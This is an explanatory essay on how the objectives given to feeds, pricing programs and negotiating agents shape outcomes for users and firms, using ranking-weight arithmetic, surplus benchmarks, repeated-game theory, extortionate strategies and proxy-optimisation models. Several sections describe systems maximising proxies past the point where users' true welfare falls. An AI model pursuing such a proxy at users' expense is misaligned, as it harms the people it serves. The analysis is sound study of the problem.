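# How the Targets Given to Deployed Optimising Systems Affect the People and Firms They Deal With

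## What a system's target is, and what it means to extract value

An optimising system is a program that compares its options and picks the one that scores highest on some number. That number is the system's objective, or target, which its makers build, train or instruct it to make as large as possible. A social media feed does this when it orders posts, a pricing program when it sets next month's rents, and a software agent when it negotiates a contract for its owner. Chat assistants are also optimising systems, because their developers train them to raise a score that represents good answers. A counterparty is anyone the system deals with whose interests differ from its owner's, such as a user, buyer, supplier, worker, tenant or rival firm.

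Whether the counterparty gains or loses depends on many things besides the target, including how much competition the owner faces and what the law allows. How much the target itself matters is an empirical question. Answering it first requires defining "target" and "extraction", because people use both words loosely.

### Three levels of target

People arguing about what a platform "optimises for" often mix up three things. The firm has a goal, usually profit. A team in the firm is responsible for a metric, such as the number of people who open the app each day. The system's target, in the strict sense, is a ranking formula, a training reward or a written instruction.

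TikTok, which makes its money largely from advertising, has all three. In *Better Feeds*, a report by academics and industry practitioners, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) say its recommender has two key metrics: how many users come back and how much time they spend. The ranking formula is different from these metrics. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote it from leaked documents as a weighted sum of four predictions: a like, a comment, the playing time, and whether the video plays at all.

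That formula has no term for money, or even for whether the user returns tomorrow. People connect it to those goals. Milli and colleagues write that on most platforms employees choose the weights, using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different groups of users. Moehring and colleagues add that firms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. A team judged on time spent will probably not keep a weight for long if it is good for users but lowers time spent, so a reform that changes only the formula may be undone if the team's metric stays the same.

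The gap between the levels varies by business. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that direct optimisation for revenue or profit is furthest along in online shopping. Subscription services need to keep customers for the long run, which current recommender designs handle badly. There is almost no gap in a pricing program that targets profit, but the gap is wide in a feed, where the formula can work against users even if no one at the firm wanted it to.

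Developers and owners can set the target of a language model, the type of program behind chat assistants, in two ways. During training, a reward scores the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. Afterwards, an owner can write an objective into the model's instructions, which is called a prompted goal. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, describes a laptop purchase that involves three objectives. The buyer wants a light laptop with a long battery life. The buyer's agent follows a written version of that wish, which specifies a weight under 1.2 kg, a battery life of at least 16 hours and one of three brands. The shopping platform pursues sales and revenue. If the buyer writes only "Buy a reliable laptop for work", the agent may pick the cheapest machine with decent reviews, which meets the instruction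 but might not satisfy the buyer.

Another of Sun's sample instructions is to get the longest battery life for under $1000. The price limit is as much a part of the target as the battery life, because maximising a quantity subject to a limit is mathematically the same as maximising a second quantity that equals the first where the limit holds and minus infinity where it fails. A shop agent with profit as its goal may score best by refusing all refunds if no rule covers them. If it must refund faulty goods within 30 days, its best option may be to stock fewer of them. Any loophole in a limit also becomes part of the target. If a price cap leaves out delivery charges, for example, the agent may score better by raising them. Two programs that both "maximise profit" can therefore have quite different targets if their limits differ.

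### How a feed turns predictions into a score

A large feed works in four stages, in the account that Moehring and colleagues give. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks out candidates from a pool that can run to billions, gives each candidate a score, and then adjusts the order, for instance to avoid repetition. The target sits in the scoring stage. A machine-learning model looks at what the user has done before and predicts how likely that user is to like, share or comment on each candidate. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed number, its ranking weight, and adds up the results:

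score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose two posts compete for the top place. For post A the model predicts a 0.10 chance of a like, a 0.02 chance of a comment and a 0.60 chance that the user, if asked, would call the post worth their time. For post B the figures are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.30. Give likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 15, and leave the survey answer out:

- A: (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.02) = 0.40
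- B: (1 × 0.06) + (15 × 0.08) = 1.26

B wins easily. Now add a weight of 5 on the predicted survey answer:

- A: 0.40 + (5 × 0.60) = 3.40
- B: 1.26 + (5 × 0.30) = 2.76

A now ranks first, although the posts, the user and the predictions have not changed. The order reverses once the survey weight passes about 2.9.

The numbers are invented, but Facebook's real weights have had this form, and those of X (formerly Twitter) do too. According to the notes that X (2026) published with its ranking code, a model predicts about fifteen reactions to each post, and the post's final score is their weighted sum. Predicted likes, reposts and shares raise the score, while predicted blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights and lower it. The feed also has hard limits. Before any scoring starts, filters remove posts by accounts the user has blocked.

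A Business Insider journalist read the values out of the code that X released in August 2026, and Social Media Today lists them: roughly 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for a report. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past reactions, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to matter at all. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points, which a predicted like probability of about 0.047 offsets.

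Some systems have no visible weights of this kind. Moehring and colleagues explain that the designers of these systems assign a value to each type of past behaviour and train a neural network to predict the value of showing an item. The designers still decide how much a comment is worth relative to a like, but that decision is in the training data, where outsiders will find it harder to see.

### Proxies, and two ways of finding out what people want

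A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of something its makers want but cannot measure directly. Feeds mostly use engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits. Milli and colleagues propose grading such signals by their "value-faithfulness", which is how much more likely a behaviour is on an item the user would value more on reflection than on one the user would value less.

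If A is the better post in the example above, likes score 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, the survey answer scores 0.30, and comments score −0.06. For this pair, a heavy weight on comments favours the worse post. The survey answer should not necessarily get all the weight, because few people fill in surveys and predictions of rarer behaviours tend to be noisier. When nobody tries to game the ranking, the user's best weight on each behaviour is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. Manipulation also matters, because a clickbait headline raises clicks without changing the article's value.

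The choice of proxy reflects an old distinction in economics between revealed preference, which is what people's behaviour seems to show they want, and stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. The two can conflict. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts close to the edge of what Facebook's rules allow draw more engagement, even from people who say afterwards that they dislike them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study of X's feed reached a similar conclusion, that the ranking wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

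One explanation is psychological. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from those reactions. What the system then shows people shapes their next reactions, which become new training data. This weakens the defence of a feed on the grounds that users keep clicking, because the feed partly causes those clicks. However, this is a position paper, and its argument does not estimate the size of the effect.

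Stated preferences can also be unreliable, because people may give answers that make them look good, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. It also isn't always clear which kind of evidence an action provides. Moehring and colleagues class a purchase as a stated preference, but also as an ambiguous signal because people sometimes buy on impulse.

### Surplus, extraction and three benchmarks

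Surplus is what a party gains from a deal compared with its best alternative. Suppose a coffee machine costs a shop $50 to supply, a buyer would pay up to $100 for it, and the shop's pricing program charges $80. If neither would gain anything from an alternative, the buyer's surplus is $20, the shop's is $30, and total surplus, the sum over all parties, is $50. The sale price affects only how the total is divided.

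A system's owner extracts value when the owner gains and the counterparty ends up worse off than under a stated benchmark. The choice of benchmark can therefore change whether an outcome counts as extraction.

The most lenient baseline is no dealing at all. The buyer paid $80 for something she valued at $100, so she is $20 better off than if she had bought nothing, and by this baseline there is no extraction. Nearly every voluntary purchase passes this test, so it rules out little except fraud, coercion and error.

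A stricter comparison is with the competitive outcome, meaning the prices at which no seller, deciding alone and only once, would gain by changing its price. Economists call any higher price supracompetitive. If competition would have brought the machine's price down to $55, the buyer is $25 worse off and the shop is $25 better off, which is extraction. Nobody observes the competitive price directly, and with few sellers it can be well above cost, so much of the dispute in real cases is about estimating it.

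The last benchmark is what the counterparty would choose on reflection, with the relevant facts and time to think. Applying it requires an estimate of how much she would then value the product, which sales records don't show. Suppose the buyer, once she has worked out what the coffee capsules cost, would value the machine at only $70. She would not have bought it at $80. She has lost $10, the shop has still gained $30, and the sale is again extraction. If she would value the machine at $90, she would still buy it at $80, and the sale would be extraction by the competition benchmark but not by this one.

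Feeds are usually free, so their users give up time and attention rather than money. The competitive benchmark helps little here, since a rival app funded by the same advertising might well rank posts the same way. Researchers who study feeds mostly define value by what users would want on reflection instead. Moehring and colleagues define long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", and Milli and colleagues define an item's true value similarly. Under these definitions, someone has to judge what users would want on reflection. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a person who probably has an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos. Asking the user doesn't settle whether the platform should refuse, because it is unclear whether the user would still want the videos on reflection.

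A dealing is zero-sum when the total is fixed, so that whatever one party gains the other loses. Haggling over the price of the coffee machine is zero-sum between $50 and $100, because each extra dollar for the shop is a dollar less for the buyer. The dealing as a whole is non-zero-sum, because the total depends on what the two of them do. At $110 there is no sale, and the whole $50 surplus is lost. A trial period that let the buyer discover the cost of capsules might prevent a bad purchase or lead her to a machine that suits her better. The prospect of dealing with each other again also changes what each party stands to gain. If a system's target counts only the owner's share, $10 taken from the buyer scores the same as $10 newly created. Whether the system takes value or creates it then depends on which is easier within its limits.

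### What each kind of evidence can establish

To show that a target caused a loss, researchers have to change the target, hold everything else constant, and measure the result against a benchmark. They can do this exactly in models and simulations, but only for invented worlds. Experiments on live feeds involve real people, but often last only a few weeks. Holdout experiments keep some users on the old design for much longer, so that slow effects have time to appear. Moehring and colleagues recommend running them for 12 months or more.

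Company records can show what staff chose and why, but they soon go out of date and are incomplete when released. Platforms change their weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once since publishing its code in 2023. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called X's later release "redacted". The August 2026 release did include the weighting parameters, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

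| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Which behaviour follows from given payoffs | Whether real parties face those payoffs |
| Models of proxy targets | When raising a proxy lowers the thing it stands for | How often real systems meet those conditions |
| Simulated markets | What pricing programs and agents do when costs and demand are known, with surplus computed exactly | Whether the result survives real customers and new competitors |
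| Training experiments | That a different reward, given to the same model, changes its behaviour | How much harm reaches actual users |
| Field experiments on feeds | The effect of a ranking change on real people | What happens once everyone has the change and creators adapt to it |
| Studies of real markets | How prices, pay or care moved where a system was in use | Often, whether the target or something else about the system was responsible |
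| Company records | Which target staff chose, and what they knew | The size of the effect, or whether the surviving documents are typical |

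## When game theory predicts that a self-interested player will cooperate

Game theory studies choices whose payoffs depend on what others choose. Its standard example of how selfish targets can lead to harm is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by taking advantage of the other, but both end up worse off if both do it than if neither does.

Suppose an online marketplace deals with a seller. The marketplace can rank the seller's goods fairly or push its own products above them, and the seller can ship good stock or poor stock. Fair dealing counts as cooperation and the alternative as defection. The marketplace's payoff comes first in each cell:

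| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Marketplace defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The marketplace does better by defecting, whatever the seller does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the seller cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the seller defects. The seller faces the same payoffs, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual defection yields 2 points in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

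### Repetition and patience

Most such dealings happen more than once. Let d stand for a player's patience, the value today of one point in the next round. It includes the chance that there is a next round. For example, if a marketplace values next-round points at 0.9 but expects the seller to return only half the time, its d is 0.45.

Suppose both sides use permanent retaliation: each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. A player can then expect one of two streams of points:

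- Keep cooperating: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)
- Defect now: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d / (1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, which means d ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Neither side cares about the other in this calculation. A program scored on this week's profit has a d close to 0 and defects, while one scored on profit over several years may cooperate. The time horizon is therefore part of the target. Firms that reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, as Moehring and colleagues say firms do, are in effect choosing a low d.

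Permanent retaliation may be an empty threat, however, because after a defection both players have a reason to call off the punishment and go back to earning 3 instead of 1. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show that in many games this possibility strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. A different penalty avoids this problem in the prisoner's dilemma. The offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both resume cooperation. The victim earns 5 during the punishment, so has no reason to cancel it. The offender earns 5 and then 0 by defecting, compared with 3 and then 3 by cooperating, so the penalty deters defection only if d is at least 2/3.

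The folk theorem generalises these calculations. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that some mix of outcomes produces those payoffs and each player gets more than it could secure against hostile opponents, which is 1 in this game. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version in which the players' threats are credible, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a more general one.

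Three points each meets that test, but so do very unequal divisions. Suppose the marketplace defects every other round and the seller always cooperates. The marketplace then averages 4 points a round and the seller 1.5, which the seller may accept because the alternative is 1 for ever. If the threat is permanent retaliation, this arrangement requires a patience of about 0.37 from the marketplace and about 0.84 from the seller, so the side with the worse deal has to be more patient. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but the theorem doesn't predict that players will reach it. Their cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when pricing programs hold prices up at their customers' expense by threatening each other with cuts.

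Cooperation is also harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. Both will defect in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin found that in a long but finite game, a small chance that the other player has different payoffs can support nearly the same range of outcomes as a game with no known end.

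Since theory allows so many outcomes, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran an experiment, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit programs and played them against each other in this game, with these payoffs. The winner among 14 entries was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won the tournaments because its matches produced high scores for both sides.

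Later tournaments make its victory look less general. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and every trained strategy won standard tournaments against them. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the settings they tried.

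A strategy's training objective also matters. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) simulated populations in which successful strategies gradually replace others. The strategies best at invading a population had been trained to maximise total payoff. Those best at resisting invasion used a "handshake", an opening series of moves by which copies of a strategy recognise each other.

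### Giving weight to the other side's payoff

So far each player has counted only its own points. Now change the objective to own payoff plus w times the other's payoff. One round then looks like this to either player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating is a best reply to a cooperator when 3 + 3w ≥ 5, that is, when w is at least 2/3. It is a best reply to a defector when 5w ≥ 1 + w, that is, when w is at least 1/4. Below 1/4 both players defect, as in the original game. At 2/3 mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, even in a single round, and above that weight cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

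When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's move. At w = 0.5, for example, defecting against a cooperator scores 5 and cooperating scores 4.5, but against a defector, cooperating scores 2.5 and defecting scores 1.5. The game then has two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates, with raw payoffs of 5 and 0. In a third, both players randomise, cooperating two-thirds of the time and averaging a raw payoff of about 2.6. In the first two equilibria, the total payoff is higher than under mutual defection (5 rather than 2), but the cooperator gets 0 rather than 1, so moderate concern for the other player can leave one party worse off than no concern.

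A player does worse if it is the only one that cares about the other's payoff. If the marketplace has a weight of 0.5 and the seller has a weight of zero, the seller always defects, and the marketplace's best response is to cooperate and earn nothing. An owner who expects selfish counterparties therefore has a reason to keep w below 1/4, unless the two sides deal with each other repeatedly.

If the game does repeat, small positive weights make cooperation easier. With permanent retaliation, the patience needed is (2 − 3w) / (4 − w), which falls from 0.5 when w is 0 to 1/3 when w is 1/4. Above 1/4, the threat to retaliate is no longer credible, because the player would rather cooperate with a defector than punish one. Negative weights make cooperation harder. A system told to beat its rival by as many points as possible has a w of −1 and needs a patience of 1, which no player who discounts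 the future at all can reach. Its owner might call it self-interested, as might the owner of a program that maximises only its own points, but that second program may cooperate in games where the first never will.

### Extortionate and generous rules

For decades game theorists assumed that no player in the repeated dilemma could force an unfair division on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one can. Their extortionate player, X, follows a fixed rule that guarantees this relation between the long-run average scores:

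X's score − 1 = χ × (Y's score − 1)

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor, which X chooses. When χ is 3, one such rule has X cooperate with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only X did, 7/26 if only Y did, and 0 if both defected.

The proof uses a determinant, a single number computed from a square grid of numbers. Any weighted sum of the two average scores is proportional to a determinant in which one column depends on X's rule alone, and another lists the payoffs in the weighted sum. If X chooses her probabilities so that these two columns match, the determinant and the weighted sum are both zero whatever Y does. Press and Dyson call such rules zero-determinant strategies.

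Y can now raise his own score only by raising X's gain three times as much. His best reply is to cooperate all the time, which gives X about 3.73 and Y about 1.91. If he always defects, both end up with 1. Remembering more rounds doesn't help him, because against a player who remembers only the last round, any longer-memory strategy produces the same scores as some one-round strategy. X's demands are limited because, as χ grows, Y's best score falls towards 1 and he loses his reason to cooperate.

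This counts as extraction if the benchmark is mutual cooperation, which would give Y 3, but not if it is mutual defection.

Press and Dyson distinguish between two kinds of opponent. One adjusts his behaviour to raise his own score without thinking about X's strategy. In their simulations with a factor of 5, every such player ended up cooperating fully, and X scored 3.94 to Y's 1.59, although they did not prove that this always happens. The other kind realises that X might change her rule if he refuses to cooperate. For him the game is an ultimatum: he can accept a poor share, or lower both their scores in the hope of a better offer. Refusing achieves nothing if X has fixed her rule and no longer responds to what he does.

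In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) replied that extortion does badly in a population where players copy whoever scores well, because two extortioners who meet earn only 1 each. They also studied generous rules, which link the two players' scores so that either both get the payoff from mutual cooperation or the generous player falls further short of it than her opponent.

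They used different payoffs, but the idea also applies to this game. Suppose a generous player always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates with probability 0.3 if only she cooperated last time, 0.8 if only her opponent did, and 0.2 if neither did. Her average payoff then always falls short of 3 by twice as much as her opponent's. An opponent who always defects outscores her, averaging about 1.89 per round to her 0.78, but he would average 3 by cooperating, so he has an incentive to switch.

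In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations that began with extortionate rules evolved towards generous ones. When mutation could produce any strategy that remembers only the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times longer near the most durable generous rules than expected by chance. Those rules could not be too generous. Under weak selection in a population of 100, the opponent's shortfall had to be at least about 51 per cent of the generous player's own. In very small populations, extortion does well instead, because each player gains mostly by beating the few others.

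*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) likewise concludes that extortion can help cooperation get started but is not the long-run outcome of evolution. The paper makes an exception for a host species and the organisms living inside it, where extortion can last. A firm and its users are more like that pair than like a single population of equals, because users do not become firms by copying them.

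Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous co-players, because people withheld cooperation even when this reduced their own earnings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners earned more than generous co-players. On Press and Dyson's reasoning, much should depend on whether people think that refusing to cooperate could change the other side's rule. Someone who believes they face a fixed program has less reason to refuse, except on principle.

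### Dividing a surplus by bargaining

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out bargaining, where two sides must agree on a split before either gains anything. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. He derived this rule from a few conditions, including that the parties leave no possible gains unclaimed and that identical parties get equal shares.

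In the earlier coffee machine example, the machine costs the shop $50 to supply and is worth $100 to the buyer. At price p, the product of their gains is (p − 50) × (100 − p), which is largest at $75, so each side gains $25. If the buyer could get the same machine elsewhere for $80, her gain from this deal would be only 80 − p. That alternative would lower the price under Nash's rule to $65, even though she wouldn't use it.

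A program could also take the Nash product as its target, which gives quite different results from a weighted sum. If the shop's program maximises its own gain plus w times the buyer's, each extra dollar on the price adds 1 to the target and subtracts w. The program therefore charges the full $100 for any w below 1 and $50 for any w above 1. When w is 1, all prices from $50 to $100 score the same. A weight of 0.9 would be more than enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does nothing for the buyer here, because a lower price, unlike mutual cooperation, adds nothing to total surplus.

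Nash's rule describes the outcome of bargaining but not how the parties reach it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the process. Two players take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1, and the other player either accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Each round of delay reduces the pie's value to the players, multiplying it by d1 for the one who proposes first and by d2 for the other.

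Let x be the share that player 1 takes when proposing, and y the share that player 2 takes when proposing. Player 1 offers just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = d2 × y. In the same way, 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

With d1 = 0.95 and d2 = 0.80, player 1 gets 0.20 / 0.24, or 83 per cent of the pie. If the impatient player proposes first instead, the patient one still gets 79 per cent, so nearly all of the advantage comes from patience. Two players who each have a patience of 0.95 split the pie about 51 to 49. For the coffee machine, an 83 per cent share would mean a price of about $92.

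Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount with every round of talks. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, the first proposer gets the whole pie, however small the difference. Software that loses almost nothing by waiting is close to this case when it faces a person with other things to do, and an owner can also instruct a negotiating agent to be patient. But the prediction is fragile. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on a game between them, as when a retailer and a supplier keep trading while they argue over new terms. Many outcomes can then be equilibria, whereas Rubinstein's model had one.

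### Applying the theory to platforms

Unlike a player in these games, a platform chooses a rule first and applies it to many users, who usually cannot see it. Each user is too small to affect the platform's score, and a user who leaves may lose contacts, reviews or years of saved posts.

These differences do most to weaken cooperation that depends on retaliation. Suppose the platform defects against all its users at once, and a share s of them notice and retaliate in every later round while the rest keep cooperating. The condition for the platform to cooperate then changes from d ≥ 0.5 to s × d ≥ 0.5. A platform with a patience of 0.95 will cooperate only if at least 53 per cent of its users would retaliate, and if fewer than half would, it will defect however patient it is. Users who leave altogether deter defection more strongly. If the platform earns nothing from them afterwards, the threshold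 falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the same platform will cooperate if 42 per cent of its users would leave.

Even these figures are based on the assumption that a platform applies one rule to all users. A platform that could tell which users would retaliate might treat them well and defect against the others. Targeting individual users also weakens the evolutionary case against extortion. *The Art of War*, a paper on strategies with longer memories, notes an earlier finding that zero-determinant strategies can be effective after all if a player can identify opponents and adapt to their type.

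There are good reasons to expect s to be small. Retaliation requires users to know that the platform has defected. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to players who see only the results of each other's moves, but its central condition is that one player's deviation must affect those results differently from another's. Feeds seem unlikely to meet this condition. A user whose feed gets worse can't easily tell whether the platform changed its weights, posters started writing clickbait, or friends had less to say. Even a user who works it out has little reason to act, since they would lose something by leaving and one departure will not change the rule.

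Press and Dyson's result applies better because its assumptions are close to the facts here. One side fixes a rule in software, and the other adjusts to whatever gives it a better result. The match is only partial, because a ranking formula does not answer each user's last move with calculated probabilities, and the theorem assumes that nobody ever leaves. If the user could leave for a rival service that offered 2.5 points a round, the extortion factor could not exceed about 1.56, and the platform's best score would fall to 3.33. With no rival, the user will accept anything above 1. In this model, easier switching protects users even if the platform's target stays the same.

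Stewart and Plotkin's result transfers poorly to a market with three or four platforms. Generous rules spread in their model because players meet copies of themselves and imitate the successful ones, but extortion did well when the population was very small, as it is in such a market. Their finding may apply more to sellers or small firms that deal with each other in large numbers.

Rubinstein's formula applies only when the counterparty can make a counteroffer, as a large supplier can. Most users can only accept or decline the terms. This is equivalent to setting d2 to 0, which gives the platform the whole surplus, up to the point where the user would rather leave. Nash's point about alternatives still applies, because anything that improves the user's position without a deal limits what the platform can take.

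Changing the objective is the only approach here that requires nothing of users. A user who keeps using the service whatever happens is always cooperating, and a weight of 2/3 on that user's payoff leads the platform to cooperate too, even if it ignores future payoffs and expects no retaliation. Weights in the middle range don't protect this user, because the platform's best reply to a cooperator is still to defect. A profit-seeking owner would have to choose the weight of 2/3, or have it imposed, even though it lowers the owner's payoff from 5 to 3. In the model, the platform takes the user's payoff directly from the table, but a real platform would have to apply the weight to a proxy.

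## Models of what happens when a proxy is maximised

Economists studied proxy targets long before online feeds existed, because employers also pay for what they can measure but want more than that. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) discusses paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

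In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can reward only the one it can measure. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for each extra unit of measured work is:

pay rate = value of the measured work − (value of the unmeasured work × the amount it displaces)

Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth $10 to a school and displaces half an hour on thinking skills. If an hour on thinking skills is worth $6, the best rate is $7. If it is worth $20, the best rate is zero, and if it is worth more than $20, the school would do best to penalise high scores.

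Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and both tasks are equally tiring per hour, a fixed fee is best because any bonus for punctuality would move all the builder's effort to finishing on time.

The fixed fee works only if the builder is willing to do some good work without a bonus, and the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point. A program doesn't enjoy work, so if it received the same reward whatever it did, it would have no reason to choose good work over bad. A feed's owner therefore can't copy the fixed fee, but could use another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies and restrict what the program may do.

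### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that optimises only its target. People value several attributes of the world, but the target includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The machine keeps raising its score on the target for as long as it can.

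The example is a feed with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four, but the target counts only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The table applies these rules to an invented starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

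| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, true value rises with the proxy. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while true value falls, eventually below its starting level. A firm that checked only the early results would conclude that it had chosen a good proxy.

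Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles at any final state, every attribute missing from the target ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it further to get more of an attribute that is in the target. The damage depends on how low that minimum is. In the table it is zero, so the final loss is under 2 points. If well-being could fall far enough, true value could end up below any given level.

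This severe result also requires trade-offs with diminishing returns, where each further point taken from one attribute adds less to the others. If the limit applied to the plain sum of the attributes instead of their squares, each point taken from diversity would add exactly one point elsewhere, and true value would stay the same. The theorem also assumes that the machine fully maximises its target, which real systems may not do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists work on limiting a system's optimisation power as one response to badly specified objectives. In the table, stopping partway would be ideal, but the owner could find that point only by tracking diversity and well-being.

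### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation for why engagement and welfare can diverge. The platform in its model aims only to make its user happy, but it can observe only how long she stays.

The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains as her welfare. She looks at items one after another, and four quantities describe what happens:

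- W is the cost of each item, meaning the value of what she could have done with the time.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one whether or not the reflective self wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

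A visit has two phases. During the first, the user is still interested. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second phase she has had enough, but continues until an item fails to hook her. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

- welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

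The reflective self anticipates all this and opens the app only if she expects to gain from the visit.

When p is zero, longer visits mean the user is more interested, so engagement is a reasonable proxy for welfare. When p is above zero, a long visit might reflect either interest or moreishness.

Suppose the user gives up 1 unit of value for each item she views, and only the first item has any value, so q is 0. If the first item is worth 4 and the moreishness is 0.5, she views 2 items on average. She gains 3 from the first and loses 1 afterwards, for a net gain of 2. If the first item is worth 11 and the moreishness is 0.9, she views 10 items on average. She gains 10 from the first and loses 9 afterwards, for a net gain of 1.

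If the platform switches from the first kind of content to the second, engagement rises fivefold and her welfare halves. She still returns, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing, so return visits, one of TikTok's two key metrics, wouldn't reveal the loss. The loss would show up in return visits if a rival app offered the first kind of content and she had time for only one app, because she would then switch. The platform has extracted nothing from her by the no-dealing benchmark, but it has by the benchmark of what she would choose on reflection, provided that it profits from the extra viewing.

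A platform that keeps raising engagement will eventually lose the user. The next table keeps the first item's value at 4 and varies only its moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

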